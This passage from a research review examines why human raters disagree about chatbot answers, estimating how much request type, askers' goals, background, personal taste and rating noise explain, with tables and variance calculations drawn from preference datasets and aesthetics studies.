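Other evidence on whether disagreement varies by topic is indirect. PRISM's ranking of models changed when people moved from unguided conversations to controversial ones, but this does not show that they disagreed more about the answers. In PRISM-X, neither the benefit of fine-tuning nor an AI judge's accuracy in predicting people's rankings differed significantly between kinds of conversation. Those results are evidence against a very large difference in disagreement between emotional wellbeing and other topics, but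 they cannot rule out a moderate one.

The table below summarizes the evidence for each kind of request. People disagree to some extent about all of them, so "Strength" means how well the evidence supports the claim that one kind produces more or less disagreement than the others.

| Kind of request | Disagreement among raters | Strength | Asker–outsider gap | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | Alpha of 0.36 in Wu and colleagues' privacy scenarios and 0.20 in Numaya and colleagues' emotional conversations | Weak: the only direct comparison found slightly more disagreement about factual conversations | Correlation of 0.14 between participants and outsiders, against 0.29 expected for an extra outsider | Weak: about 50 conversations, and no repeat ratings |
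| Creative | High entropy for many answers in Jiang and colleagues' mostly creative dataset; kappa from −0.17 to 0.72 in *CreativeInstruct*, depending on the question | Weak: no factual comparison group | Unmeasured | None |
| Advice | Judges matched forum votes in 67% of close comparisons and 83% of easier ones in Kim and colleagues' study | Weak: no factual comparison group | Unmeasured | None |
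| Factual | Alpha of 0.11 in Numaya and colleagues' conversations on assigned topics; Padmakumar and colleagues found smaller model errors when a request had one correct answer | Weak: few conversations, and model errors are an indirect measure | No sign of a gap: correlation of 0.35, against 0.17 expected | Weak: about 50 conversations, and no repeat ratings |
| Technical | Unmeasured separately | None | Unmeasured | None |

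## How much goals, background and taste each explain

Raters may disagree about an answer because they imagine different goals for the request, come from different backgrounds or have different tastes. Researchers have estimated the role of each, but their figures measure different things. Some are counts of the disagreements that seem to involve a given cause, some measure how well a fact about a person predicts their ratings, and some are shares of the variance in ratings.

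### Disagreements sorted by cause

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed count. It uses two datasets of paid raters' judgments, mostly on requests from real chatbot users. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. Each person chose the better answer or called a tie, and said whether their choice was significantly or slightly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five people rated each of about 12,000 pairs, scoring both answers from 1 to 5. The researchers treated a one-point difference between the two scores as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one.

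The researchers then selected the pairs where raters disagreed about which answer was better, leaving out those where nobody had more than a slight preference. This left 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Raters had significant preferences in both directions for 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

The researchers read 100 of the selected pairs from each dataset and drew up a list of causes. Three of them then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset to see whether they would assign the same causes. Their agreement, counting only exact matches, was a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2.

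| Cause | What differed in one example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 356 words or 53 on whether a gold or silver necklace is a better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Format | How a comparison of two regional hot pots used lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified request | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one answer described a server and the other acted as one | 20% | 22% |
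| Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Errors | An answer to a mathematical question contained a mistake | 14% | 24% |

The remaining categories concern refusals. In MultiPref, which includes requests written to provoke harmful answers, 20% of the coded cases were disagreements over which of two refusals was better. HelpSteer2 had no such cases.

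With the refusal categories included, each column adds up to about 160% because a pair can have several causes, so the percentages can't be read as separate shares of the disagreement. They also show how often each cause was coded, not how much of the variance in ratings it explains. Verbosity seems to have played a part in 38% of the coded disagreements in MultiPref, but it may have shifted each rating a lot or hardly at all. With samples of only 100 pairs, the margin of error can reach 10 points, so the difference between 38% and 44% could be chance.

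The researchers inferred why the raters disagreed by reading the answers, without asking the raters. When one answer has 356 words and the other has 53, the difference in length is obvious, but the raters may have disagreed about the advice. The kappa values show that the coders noticed similar differences, but they don't prove that those differences affected the raters' choices.

#### Noise in the coded cases

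Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreements come from individual preferences rather than raters' mistakes. Their coding can't establish this, because a careless choice can't be detected from the two answers. The "errors" category covers mistakes in the answers, and no category covers mistakes by raters.

Noise alone could produce many such disagreements. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of answers to requests from their own ChatGPT histories, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%). By the calculation applied earlier to Abercrombie and colleagues' tests, a person's choice would differ from their settled opinion about 20% of the time. Four people with identical opinions would then show some disagreement on 59% of pairs, because all four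 would make the same choice only 0.8⁴ + 0.2⁴ = 41% of the time.

This calculation ignores ties, and the rule for selecting pairs removed some of the weakest disagreements, so 59% is not directly comparable with the 39% in MultiPref. It still means that a high rate of disagreement is poor evidence of real differences between people. Pairs with significant preferences in both directions are better evidence. In the repeat test, people kept 74% of their strong preferences and 59% of their slight ones, but there were so few cases that the difference could be chance.

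### Goals

Only about a fifth of the coded disagreements, those over underspecified requests, directly concern what the asker wanted. Goals may explain more than this, because people often have a reason for wanting a long or short answer. Someone standing in a jewellery shop probably wants the 53-word answer about necklaces, while someone planning an expensive present might read all 356 words. Zhang and colleagues class verbosity as style, where taste counts for more than content. They also class complexity as style, but attribute disagreements about it to users' different "backgrounds and goals".

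The share of disagreement that goals explain depends on whether verbosity and complexity count as goals or as taste. If they count as goals, alongside underspecification, then goals played a part in 38% to 68% of the coded cases in MultiPref and 44% to 76% in HelpSteer2. The lower figures assume that the three causes overlapped as much as possible, and the higher ones that they never did. If verbosity and complexity count as taste, the share for goals falls to 20% in MultiPref and 22% in HelpSteer2.

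Researchers could separate taste from goals by following the same people across several requests. A woman who prefers short answers both when shopping and when studying for an exam has a taste for brevity, which belongs to *t* in the variance model. If she prefers short answers when shopping but long ones when studying, her preference depends on her goal and belongs to *c*. Most of the 189 people who rated MultiPref judged many pairs, about 225 on average, so researchers could check whether each person consistently preferred short answers. However, this would only show how people judge answers to other people's requests.

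The raters in both datasets were outsiders who could only guess the asker's goal, and the coding can't show how far the asker would have disagreed with them. Other evidence on goals is mixed. People who searched for "Microsoft" with the same stated goal still disagreed about more than a third of the results. When raters learned the asker's supposed circumstances but the answers stayed the same, agreement rose by at most about 5 points, which could have been chance.

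### Background

The variance model has no separate term for background. A nurse's age and upbringing may shape what prose she likes, which counts as taste. Her night shifts change what advice suits her, and this counts as context if she doesn't mention them. A study that measures the effect of "background" may therefore be measuring both taste and context.

#### How users test models on their own tasks

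Many people judge AI models by "vibe-testing", which means trying a model on their own tasks and seeing how it feels to use. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all in technical work, and found that 82% had done this. When asked how they judge answers, 92% chose correctness, 59% clarity and 41% fit with their own workflow. Workflow fit depends most on a person's work and was the least common of these criteria, but two people who both value clarity may still disagree about which answer is clear.

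The researchers also collected 40 public comparisons of models from reviews, blogs and forums, and used them with the survey to list what people test and how they judge the results. They then built a simulation with four invented programmers, each with a short description and a set of priorities. The beginner, for example, rated both clarity and a human-like manner 5 out of 5, while the advanced developer rated them 3 and 1. AI judges compared models' answers to 100 coding problems on behalf of each programmer. If only one answer worked, it won. Otherwise, the judges followed that programmer's priorities.

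The table shows how often GPT-5.1 beat the older GPT-4o.

| Invented user | Standard request | Request rewritten for this user |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 9% | 94% |
| Intermediate learner | 16% | 77% |
| AI researcher | 63% | 97% |
| Advanced developer | 88% | 82% |

The standard requests were the same for everyone, so the differences in the middle column come from the descriptions and priorities given to the judges. GPT-5.1's win rate varied by 79 points between users on these requests, but by only 20 points when each request reflected the user's background. Rewording the requests without adding anything personal had little effect. In the simulation, most of the disagreement disappeared when the models had this background information, which is consistent with the view that outsiders lack facts.

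However, the researchers built in the disagreement by giving the invented users different priorities. Six graduate students agreed with the AI judges in 89% of comparisons on the standard requests, but they too were judging on behalf of the invented users. Their check of the rewritten requests was inconclusive. The simulation shows that background could matter a great deal if real users differ as much as these invented ones, but it doesn't show that they do.

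#### Age, politics and ethnicity

Differences between groups of real people are easier to document. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), 23,404 people in the United States and Britain talked to two unnamed models at once about topics they chose, then said which was better. Across 28 models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

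Ranks can make these differences look larger than they are. Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate statistically, so a slight change in preferences could move one of them several places. Younger and older people may also have asked about different things.

Even when a difference between groups is certain, it may not help much in predicting what an individual prefers. Suppose 55% of younger people and 45% of older people prefer model A to model B. A study with thousands of participants would detect this difference, and the two groups would rank the models in opposite orders. But a guess based on someone's age would be right only 55% of the time. If the groups are the same size, age explains (0.55 − 0.45)² = 0.01, or 1%, of the variance in choices.

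*Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) used a statistical model to estimate how much the text and known facts about the rater each explained people's ratings of short texts. The facts were mostly demographic details and sometimes attitudes. Across ten sets of ratings, on questions such as whether a post was toxic or an email polite, these facts explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance in ratings. For the politeness of emails, they explained 1.4%, while differences between the emails explained 44%. The remaining 55% would include both lasting taste and noise.

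In the same analysis, facts of this kind explained 72% of the variance in votes at the 2012 US presidential election. Xu and Jurgens cite evidence that gender and politics affect how people rate offensive language, but that demographic details do not consistently explain why people disagree about word similarity. None of these tasks involved choosing between two AI answers, so the figures don't apply directly to advice or creative writing.

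#### Predicting individuals from their past ratings

Even if demographics explain little of the disagreement, the rest could still be predictable. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) trained AI models to predict a person's ratings from demographic details, from some of that person's earlier ratings, or from a short description of the person's values that an AI model had inferred from those earlier ratings. They tested the predictions on people whose ratings they had not used in training.

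In the four largest datasets, a person's earlier ratings significantly improved the predictions. Demographics generally added little, except in a survey of political opinions. People therefore differed in lasting ways that demographics did not capture. The researchers could sort people who rated toxic conversations into four groups, each with its own shared standards, and the groups had almost the same mix of ages, genders and ethnicities.

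The researchers also used about 8,000 choices from PRISM, with 20 demographic facts about each participant. Earlier choices seemed to help here too, but the dataset was too small for a confident comparison. The descriptions that best separated PRISM participants included "Appreciates simplicity" and "Appreciates nuanced and comprehensive answers", which hints that some of the disagreement over length and detail is lasting taste. This pattern could also arise if people who like simple answers tend to ask questions that need only simple answers.

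Better predictions from demographic data can be misleading. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) found that AI models given such data improved with training on five rating tasks, but largely because they learned the habits of individual raters. A rare combination of age, education and ethnicity can identify a single rater, so a model can appear to have learned about a group when it has learned to recognise one person. In *PRISM-X*, prompts with demographic details alone performed about as poorly as prompts with a fuller summary of the person.

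#### Personal facts

A person's job, health or recent events may matter more to a request than their age or ethnicity. In the main part of *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 people compiled profiles from their ChatGPT accounts and added events from the previous month. An AI model answered each person's past requests twice, once with nine relevant entries from the profile and once without. The researchers showed each person the 15 pairs of answers in which the entries made the most difference.

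| Instruction to the model | Preferred with facts | Preferred without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use facts only when they clearly help | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use facts where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use facts whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

Knowing more about the asker did not make the answers better on average. That average could hide large effects in both directions, since a person's diabetes is relevant to a dinner plan but not to a history of bread. Results also varied by model. With the middle instruction, people preferred Claude Opus 5's answers with personal facts to those without, by 48.1% to 36.5%, but preferred Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers without them, by 59.5% to 30.7%. The lack of an average improvement may therefore be partly due to models using the facts clumsily.

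An AI judge given the same personal facts predicted only 59.6% of the users' clear preferences. A model trained on other participants' choices predicted 72.8%, mostly using features of general quality, plus a few that measured how appropriately the answer used the facts. Giving an outsider the facts may therefore not help much if the outsider misjudges when people want them mentioned. The study had no human outsiders, so it can't show whether a person would have used the same facts better.

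### Taste

Psychologists separate taste from noise by having people rate the same things more than once, as in the paintings study. Suppose Anna and Ben each rate two poems out of 7, then rate them again a week later. If both give the first poem 6 and the second 3 both times, the difference in scores reflects a shared preference. If Anna gives them 6 and 3 while Ben gives them 3 and 6, and both repeat their scores a week later, the difference reflects private taste. If each person's two scores swap from one week to the next, the difference is noise.

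With many raters and many items, a statistical model estimates how much variance each pattern accounts for. *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces* describes the shared part as belonging to the item, and private taste as the interaction between the item and the person. Write *S* for the shared variance and *P* for the private variance. The private share of lasting preferences is then

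*P* / (*P* + *S*).

For the abstract paintings in the study by Leder and colleagues, *P* was 46.5% of all variance and *S* was 15.9%, so the private share was about 74%. The table compares this with their result for faces and with results from *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*.

| What people rated | Private share of lasting preferences |
|---|---|
| Speech addressed to adults | 75% |
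| Abstract paintings | 74% |
| Pop singing | 74% |
| Operatic singing | 61% |
| Lullabies | 61% |
| Speech addressed to infants | 59% |
| Male faces | 36% |

These percentages leave out noise, which can be substantial. In the study of voices, the correlation between a person's first and second ratings averaged 0.49. If about half of the variation in one person's ratings is repeatable and 75% of that half is private taste, then private taste accounts for roughly 37% of the total variation.

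People seem to agree least about things made to be looked at or listened to. *Continuous ratings of movie watching reveal idiosyncratic dynamics of aesthetic enjoyment* reports that one person's ratings correlated with the average of everyone else's at 0.85 for faces, 0.60 for natural landscapes, about 0.39 for architecture and 0.31 for artworks. More factual judgments leave little room for taste. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, ratings of a face's gender correlated at 0.87 when one person repeated them and at 0.79 between different people.

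#### Judging on behalf of other people

Hired raters often have to judge what somebody else would like. Leder and colleagues gave half their participants a similar task, telling them to ignore their own taste and rate each picture as people in general would. The private share fell from 36% to 27% for faces, but only from 74% to 68% for paintings. The participants either could not set their own taste aside or had different ideas about what other people like.

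This finding suggests that telling outsiders to think of the asker may not be enough to make their ratings of creative work more useful. But participants had to imagine people in general, and judging for one particular person whose request is on the screen may be easier.

#### From paintings to chatbot answers

The private share depends on which items people see. Leder and colleagues chose paintings that ranged from unpopular to popular. Two drafts from a good chatbot are often about equally good, so a study of such drafts might find a private share above 74% even if people cared very little which one they got.

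Creative requests also usually have a purpose, as the wedding toast did, so a person's preference for one draft can depend on context as well as taste. Psychologists have also studied how people differ in judging technical writing and peer reviews. These are closer to chatbot answers than paintings are, but they still differ from a piece written at one person's request.

### The variance model applied to two requests

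People may disagree over answers to a request for a refried-beans recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky" or to the question "Should I take the job in another city?" To measure how much of that disagreement goals, background and taste each explain, a researcher would need the variance of each term in the model. The table lists the published quantities closest to those variances.

| Term | Jabberwocky recipe | Job in another city |
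|---|---|---|
| Shared quality | 15.9% of variance, for abstract paintings | Alpha of 0.20 among outsiders, for emotional conversations |
| Taste | 46.5% of variance, for abstract paintings | Missing |
| Context | Missing | Correlation of 0.14 between askers and outsiders, against 0.29 expected, for emotional conversations |
| Noise | 22.6% of variance, for abstract paintings | 68% of choices repeated after three days, for requests of many kinds |

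#### The recipe

All the figures used in the recipe come from analogous cases. *Diverging Preferences* reports 14% and 22% for aesthetic taste, but these can't replace the recipe's figures because they are based on counts of disagreements. Jiang and colleagues' 25 votes per pair are on chatbot answers to mostly creative requests, but the votes don't separate taste from noise.

Context can affect what people want even from a comic recipe. One person might want to cook from it, while another might want to amuse a friend who loves Lewis Carroll. Only the cook needs to find the quantities among the nonsense words. Measuring this effect would require ratings from the people who made the requests, and the aesthetic studies didn't include any such people.

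#### The job offer

For the job offer, the repeat test gives a rough idea of the noise. Suppose that the strength of people's preferences follows a bell curve and that neither answer is the favourite overall. If *r* is the correlation between a person's first and second preferences, the chance that they choose the same answer both times is

1/2 + arcsin(*r*) / π.

Setting this equal to 0.68 gives an *r* of about 0.54. Shared quality, taste and context together would then account for 54% of the variation, and noise for 46%. But with 75 comparisons, the true repeat rate could plausibly be from 57% to 79%, which puts *r* between about 0.2 and 0.8. Only ten people took part, so the real uncertainty is greater. The requests came from their general ChatGPT histories, and judgments of serious advice could be more or less noisy.

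The context term is even less certain. If the context variance *c* is measured as a multiple of the total variance in one outsider's ratings, the model predicts that an asker's correlation with the average of Numaya and colleagues' three outsiders will be

0.29 / √(1 + *c*).

The observed correlation of 0.14 implies that *c* is about 3.3. Context would then matter more than three times as much as quality, taste and noise combined, which is hard to believe when everyone used the same five-point scale. But the correlation has a margin of error of almost 0.3, so its true value could be 0.29, which would make *c* zero, or it could be zero, which no value of *c* would be large enough to explain. The study therefore sets no useful limit on the effect of context.

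There is no separate figure for taste for the job offer because the outsiders in Numaya and colleagues' study rated each conversation only once, so taste can't be separated from noise. Under the model, their alpha of 0.20 means that taste and noise together explain 80% of the variation. Subtracting the 46% for noise would be a mistake because that figure comes from different people choosing between different answers, and it is a share of a total that includes variation from the asker's context.

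Demographic figures can't fill the gap either. Hu and Collier found that a few recorded facts about people could predict 0.5% to 10.6% of the variation in their ratings of short texts. Past ratings predict better, which suggests that those facts could miss most of a person's taste. For the job offer, some of those facts would also be part of the context. A man's age might affect both how bluntly he likes people to speak to him and how many working years he has left to benefit from the move.
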